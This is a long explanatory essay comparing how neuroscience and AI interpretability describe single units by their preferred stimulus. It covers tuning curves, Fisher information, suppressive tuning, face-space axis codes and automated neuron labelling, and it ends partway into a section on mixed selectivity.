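# What Preferred-Stimulus Explanations Miss: Lessons from Mixed Selectivity in Neuroscience

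## What is a preferred-stimulus explanation?

A preferred-stimulus explanation describes one element of a brain or an AI model by the input that makes it respond most strongly. Neuroscientists have described neurons this way since at least the 1950s, when researchers recording from single cells in the visual cortex looked for the pattern of light that excited each one most. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside AI models, now do much the same with artificial neurons and usually summarize the result in a label of a few words.

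In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from a neuron in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat while they shone shapes of light into its eye. The neuron responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long in the cat's field of view. It did not respond to a horizontal slit in the same place, so the obvious label for the neuron is "vertical bar".

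An example from AI comes from *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), which studied four networks that sort photographs into classes. For each network, Zhu and Cangelosi took the output neuron for the class "ladybug" and had a program adjust an image step by step to maximize that neuron's activation. All four images had red-and-black spots, so the obvious label for each neuron is "ladybug". MobileNet, the smallest of the networks, tended to produce several ladybugs at once.

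A description of that kind explains what the ladybug neuron does for the system, but only because people train classifiers to tie that output to that class and take the network's answer directly from it. Nobody assigned a role to the cell in the cat's cortex or to the units in a model's middle layers. Researchers have to infer those roles from evidence, and it isn't clear how much of that evidence a single best stimulus provides.

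### Terms, and a toy population

A unit is an element whose activity somebody wants to explain: a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a feature extracted from a model. A population is a set of units considered together. A tuning curve gives a unit's average response as a function of a stimulus or task variable. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare the neuron to a radio that picks up one band of frequencies. In the textbook case, the variable is the orientation of an edge, the curve is bell-shaped, and its peak marks the neuron's preferred orientation. More generally, a unit's preferred stimulus is the input that produces its largest response. The preferred stimulus doesn't specify the curve's width, whether it has a second bump, or how it behaves at the low end.

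The invented numbers below are the average responses of three units to coloured bars in four conditions. A condition is one combination of values of the experiment's variables, which here are colour and orientation.

| Condition | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red vertical bar | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Green vertical bar | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Red horizontal bar | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Green horizontal bar | 1 | 2 | 7 |

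Each column is one unit's tuning curve. Anyone labelling the units by their largest responses would call A "vertical bars", B "red bars" and C "red vertical bars".

Each row is the whole population's response to one condition. It is also a point in activity space, which has one axis per unit. The response to the red vertical bar is the point (9, 8, 10). With a hundred neurons, the point has a hundred coordinates and is impossible to picture, but the arithmetic is the same. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of population methods, treats this list of activities as the central object of study and follows its path through activity space during a task.

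A linear readout is a weighted sum of the units' activities, compared with a threshold when it has to give a yes or no:

w_A·r_A + w_B·r_B + w_C·r_C > threshold

Here r is a unit's response and w is its weight. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe linear decoders as simple and biologically plausible, since a downstream neuron could compute something close to this weighted sum using the strengths of its incoming connections. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 with a threshold of 5 pick out the vertical bars. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 give sums of 17, 11, 9 and 3, so a threshold of 14 picks out only the red vertical bar.

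That last readout puts no weight on unit C, the unit labeled "red vertical bars". A readout that puts weight only on C, with a threshold of 5, outputs yes for both red vertical bars and green horizontal ones, a grouping that nobody would guess from the label. C shows mixed selectivity, meaning that its response depends on more than one of the variables. So in this toy case, we can't tell from C's label whether or how a readout uses C, even though the label is correct.

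### From oriented edges to Jennifer Aniston

Hubel and Wiesel's original work on the visual cortex was more careful than the phrase "vertical bar cell" suggests. They recorded several hundred units in 24 cats but based their findings on 45 of those units, each of which they observed for two to nine hours. They used small spots of light to map where light raised or lowered a cell's firing. For the cell described above, a 1° spot in the centre produced weak excitation, a spot to one side produced a weak response when the light went off, and an 8° spot over the whole area produced no response. This map explains the cell's responses to slits. A vertical slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory flanks, while a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so the effects cancel.

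Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. For simple cells that responded best to a slit, turning the slit by more than 5–10° usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. From the map of a simple cell, they could usually predict, at least roughly, how it would respond to a stimulus of any shape. The map is thus a small model of the cell that covers weak stimuli as well as strong ones, and the label "vertical bar" omits most of that information. Maps made with spots did not work for the complex cells. For one complex cell, they found an effective stimulus only by trial and error with many shapes.

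Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, turned the practice into a theory in 1972, when he proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints the doctrine's five "dogmas". One is that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word symbolises. Another is that rapid firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present. This goes well beyond identifying the best stimulus, because it treats the neuron's firing rate as a degree of confidence that one particular feature is present. If unit C worked this way, its response of 7 to a green horizontal bar would mean fair confidence that a red vertical bar was present.

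Barlow also held that a description of what single cells do to one another is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Such a description covers much more than a list of preferred stimuli. David Marr, who studied vision as a computational problem, agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing, but he still thought the doctrine left out the level of computational theory, an account of what the system computes and why.

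Even so, the habit of equating a neuron's best stimulus with its function was deeply ingrained. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) quote a definition of the receptive field as the feature of the world that activates a neuron "and defines its function". They note that this view requires a population to divide into groups of cells, each specialised for a different variable.

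One famous example of a preferred stimulus is an actress. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. To search for preferred stimuli, the team first showed each patient around 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and landmarks. They identified the pictures that had triggered a response in at least one unit, and in a later session showed three to eight different versions of each.

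In a session with 87 pictures, one unit in the hippocampus fired to all seven that showed Jennifer Aniston alone. It averaged 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of those pictures appeared, compared with 0.02 spikes in the 700 milliseconds before a picture appeared. It did not fire to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, so no simple visual feature can explain its firing.

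These cells are strikingly selective, but they were a minority. Of 993 recorded units (some of them clusters of cells that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded significantly to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues said they did not mean to imply that there is one neuron per person. They noted that some units responded to two individuals and that the sessions had covered a tiny part of all possible stimuli. They also argued that if half an hour with about a hundred pictures is enough to find something that drives a cell, the cell probably responds to other things too.

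### The same idea in AI models

An AI model is much easier to search than a patient, because a researcher can record every unit's response to every input and repeat the experiment. The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the model, rank the inputs by how strongly they activate a given unit, and look at the top of the list. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the dataset may not contain the input the unit responds to best, and that the top examples may not provide a coherent summary.

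Activation maximisation gets around the limits of the dataset by making the input from scratch. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the idea to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on an input x. The aim is to find the x that makes f(x) largest, and the method is gradient ascent:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

The derivative ∂f/∂x gives, for each pixel, how the activation would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. The program moves all the pixels a small step (of size η) in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats. Networks are trained with the same gradient-based method, but here the program changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed.

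Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency noise that strongly excites the unit but looks like nothing to a human. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, and randomly shift, scale or rotate it at each of 1,000 steps, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after such changes build up. The resulting images look better, but they partly reflect these choices, so a picture of a ladybug no longer simply shows what the unit responds to most. Optimised images still help show what causes a unit to activate, because they contain mostly what raised the activation, whereas a photograph that activates the unit may contain many irrelevant things.

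Neither method produces words. For a long time people supplied them, by looking at the examples and writing down what they seemed to have in common, and that does not scale to hundreds of thousands of units. In 2023 OpenAI handed the job to a language model. GPT-4 wrote and scored a label for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, according to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's announcement of work by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). The procedure has three steps:

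1. Explain. The labelling model gets passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the method, call this model the "explainer" and the model under study the "subject".
2. Simulate. A language model gets the description, without the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron would be on each token of some text.
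3. Score. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the score.

The score makes this more than captioning, because a label that sounds right but predicts the neuron's activations badly will score poorly. However, the score measures only agreement with those activations, not anything about the model's behaviour.

The same procedure works on units other than a model's neurons, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope this will separate concepts that share neurons. Each feature, like a neuron, has an activation on every input, so researchers can collect its top examples and label it in the same way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to millions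 of features.

### Three claims behind one label

When somebody writes "vertical bars" next to a unit, they may mean any of the following:

- The peak claim: vertical bars are what activates this unit most.
- The signal claim: over its whole range, the unit's activity carries information about vertical bars and little else.
- The use claim: later stages of the system use the unit's activity as information about vertical bars.

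The methods above directly support the peak claim, at least for the inputs tested. The claims about signal and use need more evidence, and most problems with preferred-stimulus explanations come from inferring either one from the peak without that evidence.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give definitions that make the signal claim precise. Let s be the feature of interest and r the response. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, and I(s; r) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

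sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Sensitivity is high when the response lets an observer infer the feature. Specificity is high when the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response. Both run from 0 to 1. Because they depend on the whole range of responses, knowing the best stimulus isn't enough to determine either one.

If the four conditions in the toy population are equally common and the units have no noise, unit A scores 1 on both measures for "is the bar vertical?", so its label fully describes its responses. For unit C and "is this a red vertical bar?", the entropy of the feature is 0.81 bits. C's response always determines the answer, so its sensitivity is 1. But C's three response levels have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so its specificity is 0.81/1.5, or about 0.54, which means that its label leaves nearly half of the entropy in its responses unexplained.

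These measures also depend on which features the experimenter thought to vary. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, if every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a neuron that responds to red will look like a ripeness detector. Only apples that stay green when ripe can expose the mistake. A set of top-activating examples has the same weakness, because the examples usually share more than one feature.

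Recording alone can't fully establish the use claim, because that claim is about cause and effect. Activity may spill over from one brain area into another that plays no part in the task, and still carry information about the stimulus there. The best evidence comes from changing the activity. In a 1990 experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons with a particular preferred direction of motion in area MT, a motion area of the monkey's visual cortex. The monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. In this case, the preferred stimulus did predict how the rest of the brain used the activity.

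Interpretability researchers have made much the same distinction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes two tests for a label. The first is whether the neuron activates on all and only the text that refers to the concept, a strict version of the signal claim. In the second, researchers intervene on the neuron to find out whether it is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept affects the model's behavior at least partly through the neuron.

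How well a unit's peak response represents the rest of its tuning probably depends on where the unit is in the system. Bayones and colleagues still count tuning functions among the most direct and interpretable descriptions of the neural code in many sensory systems. But they write that neurons in higher-order circuits often respond to several things at once, in ways that are hard to interpret one neuron at a time. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want interpretability to borrow more from neuroscience, say researchers in both fields have found that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes.

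## What does a neuron's best stimulus leave out about that neuron?

Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex responds only to the orientation of a bar, and its tuning curve is a symmetrical bell that peaks at vertical. The label "vertical" is correct. But if a monkey has to judge whether a bar is exactly vertical or tilted by 5°, this neuron is a poor guide, and one whose preferred orientation is nearly 30° from vertical is much better.

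### Why the slope can matter more than the peak

A bell curve is flat at the top, so tilting the stimulus slightly hardly changes the firing rate there, but the same tilt changes it a lot on the side of the curve. How much this change helps to tell the two stimuli apart depends on the noise, because a neuron's spike count varies even when the stimulus stays the same. In the simplest common model, Poisson noise, the variance of the count equals its mean.

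Let s be the orientation, f(s) the mean firing rate and T the time over which somebody counts spikes. The expected count is T·f(s), and so is its variance. If the stimulus changes by a tiny amount, the expected count shifts in proportion to T·f′(s), where f′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. For Poisson noise, squaring that shift and dividing by the variance gives a quantity called the Fisher information:

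I(s) = [T·f′(s)]² / [T·f(s)] = T·f′(s)² / f(s)

Solla (2006), in *How Do Neurons Look at the World?*, explains that the inverse of the Fisher information is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate of the stimulus can have. At the peak of the tuning curve the slope is zero, so the Fisher information is zero too, even though the neuron is firing as fast as it can.

For a worked example, take a Gaussian tuning curve with a peak of 50 Hz, a width (standard deviation) of 20°, no baseline firing and a counting time of half a second. Measuring s in degrees from the preferred orientation,

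f(s) = 50·exp(−s²/(2·20²))

f′(s) = −(s/20²)·f(s)

I(s) = 0.5·50·(s²/20⁴)·exp(−s²/(2·20²))

The s² term grows with distance from the peak while the exponential term shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum √2 widths from the peak, or about 28°.

| Distance from preferred orientation | Mean rate | Fisher information (per square degree) | Smallest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
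| 0° | 50 Hz | 0 | unbounded |
| 10° | 44 Hz | 0.014 | 8.5° |
| 20° | 30 Hz | 0.038 | 5.1° |
| 28° | 19 Hz | 0.046 | 4.7° |
| 40° | 7 Hz | 0.034 | 5.4° |
| 60° | 0.6 Hz | 0.006 | 13° |

The tuning curve is steepest at 20°, but the information peaks further out because a Poisson neuron is less noisy when it fires less. Baseline firing would add noise there and move the peak back towards 20°.

When the bar tilts by 5°, the expected count of the "vertical" neuron drops from 25 spikes to 24.2. The standard deviation of the count is 5, so the monkey couldn't detect the tilt from this neuron in a single trial. For a neuron that prefers an orientation 28° from vertical, a 5° tilt away from its preference lowers the expected count from 9.4 to 6.4, with a standard deviation of about 3. This neuron is still noisy, but the change is about as large as the noise.

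Fisher information only measures how well a neuron separates a stimulus from its close neighbours, though. An animal may instead need to know roughly which of all possible orientations is in front of it, and then high firing rates have an advantage of their own, since they stand out from background activity. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, used a measure that takes account of both considerations. They first worked out how much each possible response r reduces uncertainty about the stimulus, then averaged that over the responses a given stimulus θ tends to produce:

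i(r) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | r)

SSI(θ) = Σ p(r | θ)·i(r)

As before, H is entropy. Θ is the whole set of stimuli, and SSI stands for stimulus-specific information. A stimulus has a high SSI if it usually produces responses that few other stimuli could have produced.

For a model neuron with a tuning width of 30°, the best-encoded stimuli under low noise were 37° either side of the peak, close to where the tuning curve was steepest. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak. Noise makes an intermediate firing rate ambiguous, because the stimulus could be far from the peak with noise raising the rate, or closer with noise lowering it. But a rate above the neuron's normal maximum can only come from a stimulus near the peak.

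Real neurons fall on both sides of this transition. Butts and Goldman took typical values for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, from earlier recordings: a tuning-curve width of 22.2°, a baseline at 16% of the peak and an average of 39 spikes at the peak. A neuron with those values encoded its preferred orientation best, while one that fired three times as much encoded orientations on the flanks of its tuning curve slightly better. The neuron in the worked example fires only 25 spikes at its peak, so on its own it may well encode vertical bars best after all.

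But a neuron in the brain rarely works alone. Crickets have a set of four wind-sensitive neurons whose preferred directions are 90° apart. At the noise level found in recordings, one of these neurons considered alone best encoded winds 67° away from its preferred direction. Tripling the noise moved the best-encoded direction to the peak of the neuron's tuning curve. Butts and Goldman then calculated what the same neuron added to the information already available from the other three. By this measure, the best-encoded direction reached the peak only at five times the measured noise. Pooling neurons averages out some of the noise, which favours encoding on the slopes of the tuning curve.

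A neuron's noise level depends partly on how long its spikes are counted. Under Poisson noise, a longer counting time gives more spikes and so relatively less variability. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a follow-up to this work, varies a model neuron's noise by changing the counting time from 5 ms to 1 s. The task also matters. In Butts and Goldman's simulations, telling apart two stimuli 6° apart always depended on the slope of the tuning curve, however noisy the neuron was, while telling apart opposite directions always depended on the peak.

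A neuron's preferred stimulus is a good guide to what it signals to the rest of the brain when the neuron is noisy, few other neurons encode the same stimulus, and the judgement is coarse. Cortical populations are large, which should favour the slopes of tuning curves over their peaks. The size of this effect is unclear because correlated noise doesn't average out and because estimates of the number of neurons behind a perceptual decision range from about four to more than a hundred, as Butts and Goldman report.

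### Neurons that fire less for a reason

The tuning curve in the worked example falls to zero, so all ineffective stimuli produce the same response. Many cortical neurons, however, fire at a steady rate while the animal looks at a blank grey screen, and a stimulus can lower that rate as well as raise it. Hubel and Wiesel used spots of light to map inhibitory flanks in simple cells. A newer question is whether the natural images that suppress a neuron most have anything in common.

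Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a mid-level visual area where neurons respond to features such as curves, textures and combinations of colours. The macaques saw thousands of photographs during the recordings, a tiny sample of possible images, so the team trained "digital twins" of the neurons, deep networks that predict each neuron's response to any image. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose twins accurately predicted responses to images left out of the training. Then they ran 1.2 million images through the twins and ranked the images for each neuron, from most to least activating.

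Some neurons, which the team called sparse, responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Others, which tended to have higher baseline firing rates, had graded responses across the whole set. There was no natural gap between the two kinds, so the team chose a convenient cutoff for skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of responses is. By that criterion, 168 of the 205 V4 neurons were non-sparse.

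For the non-sparse neurons, the lowest-ranked images resembled one another about as much as the highest-ranked images did. The team measured resemblance with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. In V4, particular contours, colours or textures suppressed the neurons. In V1, the suppressing images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, spatial frequency, phase or texture, and often in several at once.

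Textbook cells don't behave this way. When Karantzas and colleagues simulated a simple cell, its least activating images had the preferred orientation with the light and dark bands shifted. A simulated complex cell's least activating images had nothing obvious in common. In real neurons, the team saw no consistent relationship between the feature that excites a neuron and the one that suppresses it, although they have not yet measured this systematically. If that holds up, knowing a neuron's preferred stimulus gives almost no help in predicting which stimulus will activate it least.

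To find out how much the least activating image adds to predictions of a V4 neuron's response, they measured how similar each of about 200,000 computer-rendered images was to the neuron's most activating image and to its least activating one. For each neuron, they then fitted a linear model that predicted the response from those two similarities. The table shows the average share of the variance in responses that the model explained.

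| Reference images | Non-sparse V4 neurons | Sparse V4 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The most and least activating images | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Two random images | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Replacing only the least activating image with a random one made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons but made hardly any difference for sparse ones.

Adding the worst stimulus to the best one improves the description of a neuron, but the explained variance of 0.23, though well above the control, leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. Some of the gap may arise because DreamSim's measure of similarity doesn't match the neuron's tuning. The same analysis explained less variance in V1, even though the V1 twins were more accurate, and the team think this is because DreamSim represents low-level features poorly.

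A more basic limitation is that these responses are the twins' predictions, and the evidence from recorded spikes is more limited. For each neuron, the team checked the recorded response to the test image that the twin ranked lowest. In non-sparse neurons, that response was typically below baseline, as predicted, but in sparse neurons the twin's prediction of the worst image was no better than chance, because almost every image left the neuron near its minimum response. The team also found structured suppression in three visual areas of eight mice, so it probably isn't peculiar to a few monkeys.

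Suppression also changes how a readout could use the neuron. Suppose a V4 neuron fires more for concave curves and less for green dots. A linear readout that gives the neuron a positive weight can use its firing as evidence for concave curves. If the weight is negative, a drop in firing raises the readout's sum, so the readout can use that drop as evidence for green dots. The label "concave curve" would mislead anyone trying to understand the second readout. This situation may be common, because Karantzas and colleagues found that the images that most excite one neuron often suppress others in the same area.

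### Very different faces, the same response

For some neurons, the best stimulus has too many properties to show which ones the neuron depends on. A photograph of a face, for example, has a hairline, a jaw, a complexion and dozens of other properties, and the neuron could depend on any of them.

The inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, contains "face patches", regions with high concentrations of cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. A few cells in one patch, AM, respond to only a handful of people, whichever way the head is turned. A natural guess is that such a cell responds most strongly to one particular face, and more weakly the more a face differs from it. Vision researchers call this an exemplar model.

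Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested it against a simpler alternative. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 face photographs. From these they derived 25 dimensions of shape, such as the positions of the features, and 25 of appearance, such as complexion and texture. Each face then became a list of 50 numbers, or a point in a 50-dimensional "face space". They generated 2,000 faces from that space and showed them to two macaques while recording from 205 face cells.

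They found that each cell's response followed the face's position along one direction in the space, the cell's preferred axis. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later study of familiar faces, writes the rule as

r = c·f + c₀

Here f is the list of features, c is the list of weights that defines the cell's axis, c₀ is a constant, and c·f is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

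An invented cell with only two features shows what follows from this. Let x be the width of the face and y the darkness of the complexion, both measured from the average face, and let the response be

r = 20 + 3·(0.6x + 0.8y)

A face at (2, 1), a little wider and darker than average, gives 20 + 3·(1.2 + 0.8) = 26 Hz. A face at (−2, 4), narrower than average and much darker, also gives 20 + 3·(−1.2 + 3.2) = 26 Hz. The two faces differ in a direction at right angles to the cell's axis, so the changes in width and darkness cancel. With two features, a face can change in one direction without affecting the cell, and with 50 features it can change in 49 independent directions.

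Chang and Tsao confirmed this by calculating a cell's axis while they were still recording from it, then generating 144 faces spread evenly along the axis and along one direction at right angles to it. They reported that the cell's responses varied strongly with position on the axis but were nearly identical across the other direction, even though the faces looked drastically different. This also explained why the very selective cells in AM sometimes respond to several people who look nothing alike. The faces that drive such a cell are all far out along its axis, and the differences between them don't affect its response.

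Here the preferred stimulus can mislead as well as leave things out. The cell's response keeps rising along the axis, at least over the range of faces the experimenters used, so the "best" face is whichever one in the set lies furthest out, and a different set of photographs would produce a different one. The best face also has features along 49 other dimensions that don't affect the cell's response. An observer who sees that a round-chinned woman with wide-set eyes produced the strongest response could easily conclude that the cell represents that woman. Finding the axis requires the weak and middling responses too, because only comparing faces shows which differences affect the cell. Even then, the axis may be hard to label. According to a Caltech news release on the work, a cell's direction in face space combines several elementary features and doesn't correspond to any single named feature.

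Different cells have different axes, so a change that one cell misses will alter the responses of others, and the population can still register it. A linear decoder using all 205 cells could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time.

The axis model doesn't explain everything. In a comparison of 32 cells, it accounted for 57% of the variance in responses to new faces, out of the roughly 71% that noise in the data allowed any model to explain. The exemplar model did worse but still accounted for 42%. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected to the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code". They pointed out that researchers had long proposed population coding for individual faces, and called the idea of one neuron for one face a straw man. That is a fair complaint about how new the conclusion was, but it doesn't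 affect the experiment with the made-to-order faces, which is the part that matters for preferred stimuli.

### A preference that reverses in a tenth of a second

For their decoding, Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 ms after each face appeared. This common method assumes that a cell's tuning stays the same throughout that window. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Shi, Bi and colleagues, including Tsao, found that the tuning of face cells changes during it.

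Researchers wanted to settle an old argument about whether face cells treat faces in a special way or process them like any other object. They located two face patches, AM and an earlier one called ML, in three macaques and recorded from them while the animals looked at 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects. Each image appeared for 150 ms, followed by a 150 ms gap. To put faces and objects into a common set of coordinates, the team passed all the images through AlexNet, an image-classifying network, and reduced the activity in one of its late layers to 60 dimensions. They then calculated each cell's preferred axis separately from its responses to objects and its responses to faces.

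If a cell has a single axis, the axis measured from its responses to faces should match the one measured from its responses to objects. In these cells, the two axes differed. The object axes mostly pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie, as expected of cells that detect faces. The face axes pointed in many different directions, and a cell's face axis explained none of the variance in its responses to objects. As a check, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on artificial units from AlexNet, which have one axis by construction, and their two axes were correlated.

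Repeating the analysis in 20 ms windows showed why. From about 50 to 100 ms after a face appeared, a cell's face axis lined up with its object axis. The face axes then changed in less than 20 ms, at about the same time across the population. In the two main dimensions of the object space, 62% of the cells in ML clearly reversed their tuning, as did 57% of those in AM, slightly later. Other objects caused no such change, and the cells kept the same object axis throughout.

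A cell that reverses prefers different faces at different times. At 90 ms, it responds most to faces that lie furthest in the direction that separates faces from other objects. At 130 ms, it tends to respond least to those same faces, considering only these two dimensions. An average over the whole response blends the two periods and may not describe either well.

Shi and colleagues argue that the cells first detect that something is a face and then switch to telling faces apart. Along with the reversal, cells became sensitive to new features. One cell's new direction ran from close-set eyes and a sharp chin to wide-set eyes and a round chin, with changes in complexion too. The team trained linear decoders to reconstruct the face from the spikes to test what the switch achieves. Late responses gave better reconstructions than early ones with many cells, but early responses did better with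 only a few. Decoders trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa. A readout with fixed weights would therefore have to take its input at the right moment.

Strong activation did not trigger the switch. Pictures of headless animal bodies drove the cells harder on average than some faces did, yet the cells' tuning did not change. Some degraded faces triggered the switch even though they drove the cells weakly. Ranking images by total response would therefore not show which ones trigger the switch.

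The label "face cell" remains true of these neurons throughout, so the results don't show that neurons in general lack stable preferences. Outside the face patches, responses to neurons' preferred stimuli changed in similar ways, but the changes were usually weaker and less consistent. The animals only looked at pictures and had no decision to make, so the experiment doesn't show how the rest of the brain uses the late responses. The likely cause of the reversal is local wiring within each patch. Feedback from AM is unlikely to be responsible because AM switches after ML, and a simple model network in which neurons inhibit their neighbours could reproduce the reversal.

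### When the best stimulus is a good summary

Some of Karantzas and colleagues' results support describing a neuron by its preferred stimulus. For sparse neurons, only the most activating image helped to predict the responses. These neurons fire near their minimum rate most of the time and have little room for suppression, so a description of what makes them fire covers most of their behaviour. Concept cells in the human brain, which seem to keep their preference across contexts, may be an even better case. Still, the best stimulus may provide most of the description this method can find and leave most of the variance unexplained, since similarity to the reference images explained only 0.13 of the variance for sparse V4 neurons.

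Karantzas and colleagues cite several earlier studies, in both mice and macaques, in which researchers used a digital twin to synthesise an image for a particular neuron, showed it to the animal and recorded a strong response. In those cases, the claim that this kind of image activates the neuron most has solid experimental support, so the optimised images are not just an artefact of the models that generate them.

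In the most ambitious defence, *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues set out to describe neurons in V1 and V4 in ordinary language. Several of them also worked on the suppression study, and they used the same kind of digital twins, for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. From 1.2 million images, they took the 15 that most activated each neuron and, for non-sparse neurons, also the 15 that least activated it. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that can also process images, captioned each selected image in detail, then condensed each set of captions into a short description of what the images shared. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. The V1 descriptions mentioned oriented edges, fine or coarse patterns and contrast, much as half a century of physiology would predict, although nobody had given the system any neuroscience to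 work from.

Lad and colleagues then tested whether the words were enough to recover the neuron's preferences:

1. Gemini turned the description into several prompts for an image generator, Imagen 4.0, which produced new pictures.
2. A program shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture to find the arrangement that the neuron's twin responded to most, or least for a description of suppressing images.
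3. The team compared the twin's response to the best of these pictures with its responses to natural images.

The control used random images in the same search for the best arrangement. The table shows the percentage of neurons whose responses reached the most extreme 5% of their responses to natural images.

| Area and target | Images from the description | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 96.1% | 8.8% |
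| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% |

That is an impressive result for a paragraph of text, and it counts against the view that neurons in mid-level vision can't be described in words. The descriptions worked least well for suppression in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that too many kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover, or that language and image generators are bad at exact orientations and spacings.

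However, the test is easier to pass than the percentages suggest. The descriptions often left out a feature's position, size, or angle, and the search supplied those details afterwards. Angle is a large part of a V1 neuron's tuning, so a description that amounted to "a sharp edge" might pass once the program had rotated the edge to suit the neuron. The control shows that the search alone doesn't explain the results, but it doesn't show that the descriptions specify the orientation.

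The test also checks only whether images that fit the description drive the neuron, not whether all the images that drive the neuron fit the description. Chang and Tsao's face cells, for example, respond to a face's position along an axis, so very different faces can excite the same cell equally. A description of one effective face could produce similar faces that all excite the cell, but it would omit the different ones. Images in the top 5% also reveal little about how the response changes through the middle of the range, where most natural images fall. Labels that researchers write for AI units from the top of their activation range have the same limitation.

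Lad and colleagues compared two measures of how similar neurons were across the population, one based on the activity that their preferred images evoked and the other on the text of their descriptions. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, which is well above chance but leaves out most of the structure. When they compared the images directly instead of the descriptions, the correlation with the activity-based measure was 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1.

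The team ran all of these tests on the twins, and they say that showing the generated images to animals is an essential next step. They also warn that Gemini, Imagen and the network behind the V4 twins probably learned from similar photographs, so the three may match one another better than they would match a real neuron. A twin of this kind also predicts only a single number for each image. For the V4 neurons in the suppression study, that number was the spike count from 60 to 160 ms after the image appeared, which would combine spikes from before and after a switch at 100 ms like the one in the face patches.

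## What is mixed selectivity, and what can a population compute with it?

Even a complete description of one neuron's responses gives little idea of what the brain can compute with it, because a readout combines that neuron with many others. This matters most when the right action depends on two things. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that smells an unfamiliar fruit, either banana or strawberry, on another mouse's breath and later finds both fruits. The smell suggests that the fruit is safe, so the mouse should eat the kind it smelled and leave the other alone. To decide whether to eat a fruit, it has to combine the remembered smell with the identity of the fruit in front of it.

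### Three kinds of selectivity

Let a be 1 if the breath smelled of strawberry and 0 if it smelled of banana. Let b be 1 if the fruit in front of the mouse is a strawberry and 0 if it is a banana. That gives four conditions: neither, a only, b only and both. Any neuron's average responses to the four conditions fit the equation

r = c₀ + c₁·a + c₂·b + c₃·ab

The product ab is 1 only in the "both" condition. Its coefficient c₃, the interaction term, measures how far the response to both departs from the sum of the separate effects:

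c₃ = r(both) − r(a only) − r(b only) + r(neither)

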